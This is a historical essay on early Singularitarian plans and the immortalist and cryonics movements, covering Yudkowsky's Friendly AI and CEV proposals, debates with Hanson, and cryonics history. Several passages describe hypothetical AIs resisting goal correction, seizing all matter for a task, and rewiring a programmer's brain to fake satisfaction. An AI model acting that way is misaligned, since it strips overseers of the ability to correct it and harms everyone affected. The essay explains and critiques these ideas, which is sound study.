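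His case for the war itself is much weaker, and it doesn't support the claim in the principles that nanotechnology would "inevitably" lead to a short, planetwide war. In the plan he argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that helped to prevent a nuclear war, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He expected powerful organisations to race for military uses and then blackmail or attack one another. But he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos", and he couldn't find any account of the stages the technology would go through or how long each would take. He relied partly on articles and an Extropian discussion that he had found convincing. He also considered it a major possibility that the mere prospect of nanotechnology would set off a nuclear war, which he thought would set humanity back ten to fifty years without ending it.

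The forecast turned out to be wrong. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats it as evidence of a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The post rejects the excuse that the forecast was no worse than a bad school essay, arguing that very few people in their late teens or early twenties conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. One commenter replied that people who break new ground always have mixed records, and that they are useful for showing which ideas to take seriously, not for exact probabilities. That may well be a fair defence of Yudkowsky as a thinker, but it doesn't save the argument for hurrying, which needed both the danger and the date to be roughly right.

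### Would a superintelligence be safer?

The only reason Yudkowsky gave for thinking that a superintelligence would be safer than a superweapon was that "intelligence can have conscience" and so wouldn't be blindly destructive. But a conscience is only a possibility, and a superintelligence that isn't blindly destructive could still have a reason to kill everyone. Elsewhere in the principles, he considered the possibility that superintelligences would have no particular reason to be fond of humans and would break them up into spare atoms. His whole argument depends on this outcome being unlikely enough, which he assumed.

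Yudkowsky's definitions in the plan made the assumption harder to notice. He defined failure as an event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system and so permanently prevents the Singularity. He added that a war with billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure. But if an intelligent machine killed every human and survived, intelligent life would still exist, so the project would not have failed by his main definition.

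The plan also includes a method for choosing between actions. For each action, you multiply the value of each possible future by its probability given that action and add up the results, then pick the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, one action gives a 50 percent chance of a Singularity and a 30 percent chance of a nanotechnological war, while another gives 45 percent and 20 percent. If the Singularity has value S, the war has value −W, and everything else counts as zero, the first action is worth 0.50S − 0.30W and the second 0.45S − 0.20W. The second is better if W is more than half of S, so it can be right to accept a lower chance of a Singularity in return for a lower chance of war.

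Yudkowsky never did this arithmetic for his real decisions, because he thought rough comparisons were enough. The example includes only one kind of Singularity, but hurrying can change which kind people get. If a rushed AI is more likely to kill everyone, the calculation should include that risk, which could reverse the result. He left it out because he thought humanity couldn't "afford to be picky" about the kind of Singularity it got.

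### Nonsuppression and the case against delay

If nanotechnology was going to destroy the world, the obvious response was to slow it down. Yudkowsky told followers not to try. Nonsuppression means that Singularitarians don't ban or sabotage other people's technologies, even those they consider deadly. He gave four reasons:

- A ban in the western democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. If the Allies had refused to develop nuclear weapons in the Second World War, he argued, they might have handed victory to Hitler, or later to Stalin.
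- For everyone who loves one technology and fears another, there is probably someone with the opposite view. If both sides try to sabotage each other, both lose.
- Fear of technology spreads. Politicians who began by regulating nanotechnology would move on to AI.
- People can't trust their own judgement about what to suppress. Research on nanotechnology might turn out to be necessary for building the hardware that AI needs.

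Followers could, however, oppose a project that had deliberately acted against them, and Yudkowsky fully supported efforts to stop dangerous technologies from spreading to more countries or groups.

The nuclear example shows that it can be dangerous for one side to hold back alone, but not that countries can't agree to hold back together. The controls on proliferation that he supported already depend on some cooperation of that kind. His point about human judgement is the best of the four, but it also weakens his case, because people who can't tell which technology to stop may not be able to tell which one to race to build.

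Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky added that delay was pointless, because a later generation would face the same choice while people now alive would have died of old age. Those deaths are a moral reason not to wait, but they don't affect whether the species survives. The choice would stay the same only if people learned nothing useful in the meantime. By the time of the revision, Yudkowsky was working on how to make an AI's goals safe, a problem that extra time might help solve.

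Yudkowsky offered even less support for the claim that AI could win the race. He called his plan "plausible" because he thought AI research was easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up.

### Endless life and the Shiva-Singularity

Apotheosis is the principle closest to immortalism. Yudkowsky hoped for endless growth in mind and character for every human being, and for life "without bound, without end". He noted that 150,000 people die every day, and he listed death and old age alongside child abuse, poverty and tyranny as things he was working to stop permanently. Followers had to be open to the hope of Apotheosis but didn't have to put it first, and Yudkowsky insisted that it could never be a promise.

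In the plan, Yudkowsky also advised writers not to recruit the public by holding out eternal life as a "big carrot", because people who fear technology already consider it unnatural. He wanted writers to appeal to courage and the wish to heal the world. He thought it would be unethical to get readers attached to Apotheosis and then use that attachment to persuade them there were no risks.

Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky wrote that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay alive until Apotheosis. In the next paragraph he imagined knowing for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including him. He called this a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction, and thought it might still be a goal that all of humanity could share. Dying while creating something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age or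 in a nanotechnological war. He also suggested that superintelligences that destroyed humanity might be right to do so, and that people who understood the issues well enough would agree and commit suicide.

He called this future much less attractive than Apotheosis, and he raised it partly as an exercise, because a possibility becomes less frightening once someone has thought about it openly. But an immortalist could hardly accept his comparison, since it makes no difference to someone who wants to go on living whether a better mind takes over after they die. The comparison may also help explain why he put so little effort into asking whether a superintelligence would be kind, since he could see some point in the Singularity even if it wasn't.

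### The FAQ

The movement also had a shorter guide for newcomers, Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, which answered common questions from people who already knew about transhumanism. Worley still explained the Singularity with the speed explosion, the model that Yudkowsky had given up in 1998, but he was much more direct about safety than the principles were. He wanted the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible", and he thought that an AI built at the time to bring it about would very probably turn out unfriendly, dumb or evil.

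Worley expected this risk to fall a good deal within a few years, because the research that brought the Singularity closer would also make it safer. He gave no reason why safety should keep up with progress toward the Singularity. If the risk was high and falling, that was also a reason to wait, but he rejected delay because he thought the Singularity would save millions of lives.

Worley described the Singularity as inevitable and said this was why Singularitarians concentrated on making it safe. Yudkowsky had written only of making it more likely. But Worley can't have meant "inevitable" strictly, since he also reported that most Singularitarians would take its absence by 2030 as a sign that some disaster had prevented it. He thought that by 2040 people could fall back on brute force and try all possible code until they found a Friendly AI. He didn't explain how anyone would survive the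 dangerous programs the search might find first.

The FAQ also gives individuals more choice than the principles do. Worley wrote that after the Singularity, people could live forever, or die after a while if they felt like it. Those who feared the Singularity could work on making the technology safer, so that they might go on living much as before while others moved on. But he urged them not to block the project, so they could choose only after others had brought about the Singularity.

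According to Worley, Singularitarians differed from other futurists in working only on technologies that led to the Singularity. They left other advances until afterwards, when these would either be unnecessary or come quickly. Someone who took this advice could want to end death as much as any immortalist and still do no work on ageing or cryonics.

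## How did Singularitarians plan to make an intelligence explosion safe for people?

Worley's advice to leave other work until after the Singularity made everything depend on how the Singularity went. In Yudkowsky's plan, the outcome depended on a single machine, the seed AI. Each time it rewrote its own code, it would become a better programmer and could attempt a more ambitious rewrite. Good's intelligence explosion would then happen inside one system, and that system's goals would determine what happened to everyone else.

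### Why the first goals would matter most

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) predicted that one seed AI would most likely improve itself to superintelligence, develop nanotechnology as fast as physically possible, and potentially gain "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He thought designers should prepare for this even if they considered it unlikely, and compared their task to designing a toll bridge. To be safe, someone forecasting the bridge's income should assume half the expected traffic, but its designer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Likewise, he argued, AI designers should assume that the AI might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that nobody would be able to switch it off, and that a single serious mistake in the first version could be permanent.

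A mistake in the AI's goals would be especially hard to correct because the AI would have a reason to resist the correction. Suppose an AI has three goals and its programmers want to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self will work towards all three goals if it refuses the change, but only two if it agrees. It judges these outcomes by the goals it has now, so it refuses. It needs only the ability to predict and compare outcomes to reach this decision, not fear or resentment.

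Yudkowsky's example of a harmless-looking goal is solving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The AI works out that more computing power would help, so it converts all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone in the process. It does this without malice, because its goal includes nothing about people. If the programmers notice in time and try to change the goal, the AI will resist because it calculates that a new goal would make a proof less likely.

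The argument assumes an AI that has definite goals and treats them as certainly correct. Yudkowsky's first proposal was to remove that certainty. For several years before that, he had seen no problem to solve.

### From trusting intelligence to designing goals

In a series of essays written in 2008, Yudkowsky reconstructed how he had come to trust any superintelligence, and how he had stopped. The argument he held in 1997, as he gives it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, goes roughly like this:

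1. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility makes no difference to any decision and people can ignore it.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, although they don't know what it is.
4. Humans have failed to find it, so they should build a superintelligence to find it for them.
5. If the superintelligence then kills everyone, either that was the right thing to do or nothing is right, and in neither case was it wrong to build it.

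The last step protected the argument completely from the obvious objection. Yudkowsky later came to think its main mistake was assuming that "right" means whatever would compel any possible mind to act. People who call murder wrong aren't predicting that every sufficiently clever machine would refuse to commit it. A machine could understand exactly what people mean by "right" and still have no reason to care about it.

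According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, before Yudkowsky found this mistake, he noticed what looked like a small gap in the argument in 2000. He believed that if anything was right, building a superintelligence was, so nobody could have a legitimate reason to fight over the project. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Those people would have a reason to support a rival project that respected their wishes. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky didn't want to take money from someone who would regret giving it. So he began working out how to give an AI a backup morality, in case there was no true one for it to discover.

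The objection that opened the gap was the ordinary wish to stay alive, which is also the starting point of immortalism. In the 1997 argument, that wish mattered only if some higher truth justified it.

Yudkowsky's view changed slowly. In 2001 he still regarded a built-in morality mainly as insurance. He kept arguing against restricting technology, and he still wanted the institute to start writing code as soon as it had enough money. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates the full reversal to late 2002, when he realised that his earlier designs would have killed everyone, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that he had to stop and admit that he didn't yet know how to build a safe AI. He explains that he had known since 2000 that an AI might need a morality, but hadn't really believed that the project could fail.

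Yudkowsky wrote these essays six to eight years after the events, as a confession with a lesson for other AI researchers, and he warns that he doesn't fully trust his memory of the 1997 argument. But a footnote in the 2001 design also mentions his move "from objective morality to Friendliness", so he didn't invent the change afterwards.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

The Singularity Institute published the design on 15 June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky divided the problem into three things an AI needs: to make the right decision in a particular case (content), to be able to learn what the right decisions are (acquisition), and to want to learn them (structure). He thought that most people who debated AI morality argued about content, and that this was nearly useless by itself. Since programmers were almost certain to make mistakes, he thought the important thing was to build an AI that would help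 correct them.

He assumed that the AI would mostly respect what each person wanted. It would try to prevent involuntary pain, death and interference, and to fulfil people's requests. It would treat death as bad only for someone who didn't want to die. People could choose to go on living, and probably also to die, without anyone being able to stop them. Most immortalists ask for this choice, so such a Friendly AI would have given them what they wanted without taking a position on whether a longer life is better.

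He also wrote that such a machine might become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space, under which killing someone without permission would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. He treated this as a possible outcome rather than as part of the design.

The structure was the new part, and it had several layers:

1. The AI treats its highest goals as guesses about something outside itself, namely what Friendliness really is. Yudkowsky called this "external reference semantics". The AI regards its programmers' statements as evidence about whether its guesses are correct.
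2. The AI looks for the reasons behind those statements, the principles and habits of thought that led the programmers to make them. It can then notice when the programmers have broken their own principles. It could even, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Creating Friendly AI*, pick up moral ideas that the programmers had without being aware of them.
3. The AI regards its own design as something people made for a purpose and might have got wrong. If a programmer types "Fierndly", the AI should see that a slip of the finger caused the word. It should treat a mistake in its basic architecture in the same way.
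4. The AI gradually replaces what it learned from its particular programmers with what nearly all humans share. Selfish wishes largely cancel out, because each person favours someone different, while shared ideas of fairness add up.

In the first layer, the AI can revise its goals using ordinary probability. Yudkowsky imagined 100,000 possible worlds and an AI that is 90 percent sure its plan is Friendly. In the 90,000 worlds where the plan is Friendly, the programmers approve in 72,000, say nothing in 17,991 and object by mistake in 9. To complete the example, we can assume they object in 8,000 of the 10,000 worlds where the plan is not Friendly. If the AI hears an objection, it is in one of 8,009 worlds, and the plan is Friendly in only 9 of them, so its confidence drops from 90 percent to about 0.1 percent. An AI that wants to be Friendly then has good reason to let the programmers change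 its plan.

An AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis would then want a proof only to help the person who asked, and turning that person into a computer wouldn't help them. Even if the programmers had foolishly made the proof its highest goal, the AI would treat that goal as a guess, and a single objection would make it reconsider.

The objection has to come before the AI acts, however. In one of the document's dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mummy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of him. It agrees to revise its goals when he protests, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest. A better version asks first, because a ten-second delay does almost no harm if the plan is right. In another dialogue, the AI decides that only the programmer's satisfaction really matters and proposes to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied with anything.

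Yudkowsky recognised that this second failure is a serious problem for the whole approach. If an AI's goals depend on a signal, the AI may come to pursue the signal itself, and he warned that calling the strength of a goal a "probability" doesn't make it one. The later layers were meant to prevent this by pointing the AI to the programmers' reasons. But he described those layers in words and diagrams and called his conclusion about them very tentative, and nobody knew how to write a program that could distinguish a person's reasons from their keystrokes.

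### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) returned to the question of what a Friendly AI should try to do in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He now considered this a secondary problem. The hard part was to design any goal that would survive self-improvement and not wipe out humanity by accident. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. But anyone who solved the hard part would still need a goal worth giving the machine.

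He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is A, but in another sense he wants B, since he would have asked for it if he had known. Yudkowsky called what Fred wants in this second sense his "volition". He proposed that the AI should work out the volition of all humanity, in roughly these steps:

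1. Study people's minds in detail.
2. Predict what they would want if they knew more and thought faster.
3. Allow for their wish to be better people. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition doesn't include the murder.
4. Allow for how people would influence one another as they "had grown up farther together".
5. Act only where the predicted wishes agree. Agreement depends on strength and clarity as well as numbers, so a strong wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60 percent.
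6. Require less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen.
7. If the predictions are too chaotic, call a programmer or shut down.

The AI would also apply this procedure to the procedure itself. Yudkowsky called his proposal an "initial dynamic", a starting point meant to find out what people would want in its place. The answer might be another kind of AI, a constitution or no AI at all. He considered this ability to be replaced the main advantage over a list of moral rules. He argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so even an AI that perfectly followed ten commandments would ignore everything they left out, and nobody could add it later.

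Under this proposal, solving the Riemann Hypothesis would never be the AI's own goal. The AI would predict what the person who asked, and everyone else, would think of the plan if they understood it, and practically all of them would reject the plan. The programmers wouldn't need to notice the danger or object to it, which removes one weakness of the 2001 design. But the AI would have to predict billions of people's considered wishes correctly, which is far harder than listening to an objection.

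The proposal also did not guarantee immortalists an end to ageing. Yudkowsky gave ageing, growing weaker and dying as an example of a background rule of the present world, and said he would prefer the opposite. But he deliberately left his preferences out of the starting point. He trusted that humanity's extrapolated wishes would not support ageing, but if they did, the AI would have no instruction to end it.

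That trust depends on people's wishes becoming more similar as they learn and think. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that they won't as one of the proposal's main problems, along with the extreme difficulty of building it. Yudkowsky's answer to the first problem was that the AI would shut down if it found too little agreement. But shutting down would not be safe if another project were about to launch something worse, as the whole movement had assumed.

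Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, welcomed the removal of vague terms such as "valid" and "good" but objected that the theory still discounted politics before the Singularity. Yudkowsky argued that programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Even people who accept that may doubt that this particular group will keep its word, and they can't inspect the result until it is running.

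Yudkowsky gave up both proposals. He added to the 2004 essay that it had become obsolete within two days, because he had confused a good way to start with a good world to live in. He also wrote that he might scrap the idea entirely in 2005. He kept the idea as a distant ideal after 2005, but by 2022 he had ruled it out as a goal for the first powerful AI, saying it was too complex to get right on the first try.

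### Enhance people, stop the research or let projects compete

Both designs concerned an AI built by one careful group. People at the time proposed at least three other ways through the same danger.

Yudkowsky took Vinge's idea of amplifying human intelligence seriously. In the 2001 design, he required a Friendly AI to be at least as trustworthy as any uploaded human who had improved themselves to superintelligence. In December 2002, according to a quotation in a comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he said he would like to see research organisations work on human enhancement and would offer them his ideas. But he thought they would need at least a hundred million dollars a year and a way around the American drug regulator, and meanwhile computers kept getting faster. His objection was mainly practical. If enhancement is safer but slower, it becomes a good plan once someone finds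 a way to slow down AI.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Their products could copy themselves, he wrote, and small groups could make them. He wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them, which he called "relinquishment". He cited as a precedent the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same.

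The precedent supports both sides. A great power abandoned biological weapons, and most countries then signed a treaty against them. But the Soviet Union signed too and secretly built a huge weapons programme. Joy knew that verification would be difficult, and AI research is harder to detect than a weapons factory. Yudkowsky opposed relinquishment for the reasons he had given under Nonsuppression, and in his 2001 design he marked both relinquishment and regulation with a minus sign. He held part of this view for a long time. Asked what he would do with unlimited power over AI research, he told John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he couldn't see any reasonable law delaying AI for very long on a planet full of computers. Joy's idea has outlasted the designs meant to make it unnecessary, since the institute Yudkowsky founded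 now calls for a halt.

Others preferred to rely on markets and many competing projects. If AI improves gradually and in many places, each system has to trade and cooperate with people to get what it needs, and the others can stop any system before it does much harm. This approach doesn't require anyone to solve moral philosophy in advance. Yudkowsky thought it was too optimistic, and warned that one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage without the agreement of a majority. He also thought that people distrust concentrated power because humans evolved to abuse it, and that a properly designed AI would have no such tendency. But that only helps if the designers succeed, while competition offers some protection even if they fail, as long as no competitor gets too far ahead.

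### Could one project leap ahead?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated that question in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, ten years after their exchange on the Extropians list. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that claims to have tools for improving its own tools. It plans to work privately until its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries, and so more or less take over the world. The possible profit is so enormous that even a tiny chance of success should interest an investor. Hanson asked what it would take to convince someone that the company had even that tiny chance.

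He had in mind Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart had set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced remarkable inventions, but it didn't leave the rest of the world behind, because other people copied and improved on its work, as people usually do.

Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need to do something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. He thought a self-improving AI might qualify. Engelbart's team could improve its tools but not the brains that designed them, whereas a seed AI would improve the designer itself.

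This explains why Engelbart's failure doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't establish that one project would win. A strong feedback loop could speed up the whole field if projects learn from one another's results, hire one another's staff and buy one another's products. To get far ahead, a project has to improve faster than its ideas spread to the others, which would be possible on Yudkowsky's timescale of hours or weeks but not on Hanson's timescale of years. If Hanson is right about the speed, the case for putting so much effort into one machine's goals is much weaker, although unsafe goals spread across many machines would be a problem too.

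The sociologist James Hughes, a prominent transhumanist, criticized the plan as magical thinking because it relied on a small group building a benevolent machine that would protect everyone from all the other machines. This criticism fits Yudkowsky's position in 1998, when his main evidence was that he personally thought he could do it, better than it fits his later views. By 2004 he was writing that the technical problem might be too hard and that he would trust no design until he saw it work. He also argued that a small group might be enough because the AI would do most of the work itself. Whether Hughes was right depends largely on whether that argument holds up against Hanson's objection. Hughes wanted democratic governments to manage the risk, but the Singularitarian plans included almost no role for them.

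Even some people who accepted the plan's premises doubted that Friendliness should be solved first. Commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He also expected Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to finish first. Another commenter replied that finishing sooner was pointless without knowing that the result would be good. A third hoped that if one group solved safety while another built the AI, someone might combine the two. That would require the second group to wait, or at least listen, and neither of Yudkowsky's designs included a way to make it do so.

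## How did campaigners against death come to look to the Singularity?

Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to let people live for as long as they wanted. Others had been campaigning against death since the early 1960s, and their first plans relied on cold storage, transplant surgery and public money for research, not on a superhuman mind. They began to consider the Singularity later, mostly through nanotechnology.

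### Ettinger and the freezing of the dead

Robert Ettinger, the American physics teacher whose book launched cryonics, got the idea from a magazine story. According to Biostasis, he was twelve when he read Neil R. Jones's "The Jameson Satellite" in July 1931. In it, a professor's chilled body orbits the Earth for millions of years until aliens who have conquered ageing revive him. Ettinger was wounded in the war in 1944 and spent several years in an army hospital, which gave him time to write a story of his own. In "The Penultimate Trump" (1948), a rich man is frozen when he dies and wakes up young and healthy.

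Ettinger, in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1962), made the same proposal in earnest. His argument has four steps:

1. Chemical activity stops at a low enough temperature, so a frozen body hardly changes.
2. Medical technology keeps improving.
3. One day it may be able to cure whatever killed the person and repair the damage that freezing did.
4. People who die before then should therefore have their bodies frozen, and wait.

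The third step matters most, but it doesn't explain how anyone would carry out the repair. It doesn't need to say when the repair would happen, because a frozen person can wait as long as the freezer keeps running.

In a passage that Vice quotes, Ettinger promised that the people he hoped to revive would be "not merely revived and cured, but enlarged and improved". According to the book description *Robert Ettinger* (2023), in *Man into Superman* (1972) he saw a "discontinuity in history", with mortality and humanity on one side and immortality and "transhumanity" on the other. Vinge described a similar break a decade later, but he placed it at the arrival of a superhuman mind rather than at the end of mortality.

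Few people took up the offer, and most of the early companies failed. The newsletter writer bheater reports in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?* that James Bedford's is the only body frozen before 1974 still in storage. The others thawed when the companies went under. Two organisations from the 1970s have lasted, the Alcor Life Extension Foundation and the Cryonics Institute. Ettinger became the Cryonics Institute's 106th patient in 2011, joining his mother and his two wives. Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024) gives a little over 200 people for Alcor and another 200 for the Cryonics Institute, so the two main organisations had about 400 patients after sixty years of campaigning.

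### Harrington, FM-2030 and the long wait

Alan Harrington, an American novelist, turned the cause into a philosophy in *The Immortalist* (1969). "The philosophy that accepts death must itself be considered dead", he wrote (quoted in Silva, *Immortalism*, 2009). He thought religion and philosophy had trained people to accept death, and that this acceptance held medicine back more than any lack of technology did. He also blamed the fear of death for much of human violence and madness. He argued that people with unlimited time for love, work and play would no longer be a danger to themselves.

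Reviewers found this lively but badly supported. Time's *Books* called it a "loosely buttressed personal obsession". Kirkus Reviews (1969) asked where everyone would live on a crowded planet, and how people who can't decide what to do on a Saturday night would fill eternity.

Harrington's technologies were organ transplants, artificial body parts, freezing and injections of DNA. Others also wanted a large public effort. Silverstein's history of the subject, *Conquista da morte*, describes a wave of such books in 1968 and 1969. Robert Prehoda wanted the United States to make longer youth an official national goal, and Gerald Feinberg, like Harrington, called for a programme on the scale of the Moon landings.

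According to Kirkus Reviews, Harrington expected success after several generations of determined research. That forecast was discouraging for anyone who hoped to survive personally, and Harrington died in 1997. People who wanted to live to see that success could turn to cryonics to preserve them until then, and later to the Singularity as a way to shorten the wait.

The futurist F. M. Esfandiary taught at the New School for Social Research in New York in the 1960s and gathered a group of optimists called the UpWingers. He changed his name to FM-2030, after the year in which he hoped to turn 100. He expected geneticists, biologists, space scientists and many others to transform human life together, without any single decisive machine. He died in 2000, and the cryonics organization Alcor stores his body.

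### Why a superintelligence looked useful

Among the Extropians, having yourself frozen was close to common sense, and many had already arranged it. Krieger and colleagues wrote in their FAQ that "Being frozen is the second-worst thing that can happen to you", the worst being to die without it. The FAQ repeats an argument by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who set out the choice in a table with four outcomes. If you sign up and cryonics works, you live. In the other three cases you are dead, so only signing up gives you a chance.

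Merkle's table leaves out the price and the odds. The odds depended on whether anyone could repair a frozen body, and the Extropians had an answer that Ettinger had lacked in 1962. They reported that under a microscope, freezing damage looks mainly like large cracks whose edges fit together like jigsaw pieces. Machines that worked molecule by molecule might close the cracks and also fix whatever had killed the patient. Robots small enough to enter living cells could repair proteins and DNA in the same way, which would end ageing. One of the FAQ's writers thought such technology could arrive in as little as ten years, though he guessed 20 or 25.

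Uploading needed a computer powerful enough to run a model of a brain and tools fine enough to map one. Both were a long way off when the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote *After Life* in 1989. He rated ordinary laboratory computers as roughly equal to an insect's nervous system, and the largest supercomputers, which cost $10 million or more each, as equal to the one-gram brain of a mouse. A human brain weighs about 1,400 grams. The Extropian FAQ again proposed nanotechnology, which would supply both the computers and the tools. It might also replace a living brain one neuron at a time, so that the person never lost consciousness and no duplicate existed.

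Both hopes depended on nanotechnology before they depended on AI. Superintelligence mattered because it could do the engineering, and Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to develop nanotechnology as fast as physics allowed. An immortalist who believed him no longer expected to wait several generations for human researchers to develop it.

A shorter wait also makes cryonics more likely to work, because the company storing the bodies has less time to fail. Merkle joked that a proper trial of cryonics would freeze some patients and check on them after 150 years. If a company has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting that long is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 percent. If revival becomes possible in 2035, the Extropians' date for the Singularity, a company that was storing bodies in 1998 has to last only 37 years, and its chance rises to about 69 percent. The cryonics companies of the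 1960s failed at a far higher rate than the assumed 1 percent.

But Merkle's table has no row for a superintelligence that kills everyone, including the people in cryonic storage. In the LessWrong discussion *Best shot at immortality?*, one contributor recommended biological life extension for older readers and cryonics for everyone as an insurance policy, but added that an unfriendly AI would make the whole question moot.

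A more recent version of the hope is that AI will help extend life without freezing or uploading. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) describes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis telling a meeting of longevity clinics that the body has forty trillion cells, each running a billion or more chemical reactions a second. He said that no human can understand this but AI might, and that robots would soon be able to run a million experiments a day. Automated laboratories would partly answer the worry that biology can't be hurried, but they can't quickly show whether a treatment keeps people healthy at 120, because people would have to live that long first.

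### The Immortality Institute and its book

The Immortality Institute was a membership organisation built around online forums, and its mission was "to conquer the blight of involuntary death". In 2004 it published *The Scientific Conquest of Death*, a collection of eighteen essays. Bruce Klein, the institute's chairman, was the commissioning editor. Half of the essays are about science. The editors' summaries show that they were willing to consider many different ways to conquer death.

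| Authors | Route | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Rose, Aubrey de Grey, João Pedro de Magalhães, Michael West | Understand ageing, then prevent or repair it | Biology and medicine, including stem cells |
| Robert Freitas | Send tiny medical machines into the body | Molecular manufacturing |
| Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky | Rebuild the body and eventually replace the brain | Nanotechnology |
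| William Sims Bainbridge | Record a person's personality, feelings and tastes | Digital archives, and perhaps later a way to copy the self |
| Brian Wowk | Preserve the brain until one of the other routes works | Whatever later science can do |

The editors introduce the book and its science essays without mentioning the Singularity. Four of the nine authors thought defeating death required only better medicine. Kurzweil and Minsky came closest to the Singularitarians. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky wrote that people would eventually replace their brains entirely and then choose how long to live, "with the option of immortality". He described this as something people would do for themselves over time, without relying on a single machine.

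Rose, an evolutionary biologist, calls an organism biologically immortal if it does not age, although it can still die. He defines ageing as a lasting decline in rates of survival or reproduction that occurs even in excellent conditions. His example is *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal whose survival rates hardly fell over very long periods in the laboratory. Experiments on caged insects in the early 1990s also found that death rates stop rising late in life. Rose attributes this to natural selection, which removes genes that kill the young but does little to remove genes that kill the old. Its force weakens with age until it reaches zero, and since it can't become negative, the damage then levels off.

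Few immortalists would settle for immortality by Rose's definition. An animal with a constant 50 percent chance of dying each year meets it, yet has less than one chance in a thousand of living ten more years. The level of the risk matters as much as whether it rises. A person whose risk stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year would have an even chance of living nearly 700 more years, but would still die eventually.

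Even if medicine stopped ageing, people would still die from accidents, murder and new diseases. In a hostile review, the Center for Bioethics and Culture points out that even de Grey suggests people may one day have to back up their minds onto something more reliable. Anyone who wants such a backup needs the brain science and computing that uploading requires, and has the same reason as other immortalists to hope for a superintelligence.

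The editors included some skeptics. Manfred Clynes questioned whether any computing device could have a proper sense of time, a possible problem for people who plan to live in one. The literary scholar Eric Rabkin argued that a life without limits is no life at all. The reviewer worried about a world in which people died mainly by choice, because they had nothing left to live for.

The word "immortality" also hurt the institute's credibility. In January 2011 the institute adopted a second name, LongeCity, because the old one put off both academics and the public, according to *Longecity.org*.

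### People in both movements

Klein belonged to both movements, probably at the same time. In 2005 he was travelling around the United States to film life-extension advocates and had more than a hundred hours of tape, according to Fight Aging!'s *A Conversation With Bruce J. Klein* (2005). Three years later he wrote to Yudkowsky's SL4 list, addressing its members as "My fellow Singularitarians" and inviting them to the Singularity Institute's annual conference (Klein, *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, 2008). The computer scientist Modha, who spoke at the conference alongside Kurzweil and Diamandis, names Klein among the people who organised and ran it (*Singularity Summit 2008*, 2008).

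Klein sent the invitation from an address at Novamente, an AI company led by Ben Goertzel, and the two men also created a series of conferences on artificial general intelligence. Goertzel was involved in both movements. Aging Analytics' *Ben Goertzel* lists him as the Singularity Institute's director of research and as head of Biomind, a firm that sold software for analysing biological data, and mentions his interest in using computers to study ageing. Max More had also moved between the two movements. He co-founded the Extropy Institute, and was running Alcor when he and Vita-More edited a collection of transhumanist writing in 2013. The investor Peter Thiel gave money to both causes.

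Michael Anissimov is the most useful case, because he explained how he ranked the two. Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Anissimov* describes him as a founding director of the Immortality Institute, a co-founder of the Singularity Summit and media director of the institute that Yudkowsky founded. He told immortalists that they should not concentrate on funding life-extension research. His reasons were these:

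- A catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy every hope of a longer life, so the risk deserves attention even if it is very unlikely.
- Companies and patients already have strong reasons to develop life extension, so it will arrive by default if humanity survives.
- Hardly anyone has a comparable reason to work on preventing such a catastrophe, because each person expects someone else to do it.

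Worley had also told Singularitarians to leave other technologies until later, but he expected the Singularity to produce them. Anissimov's argument would hold even if the Singularity never came. Its weakness is that "by default" sets no date. Treatments that arrived in 2100 would prove him right but come too late for almost every member of the Immortality Institute.

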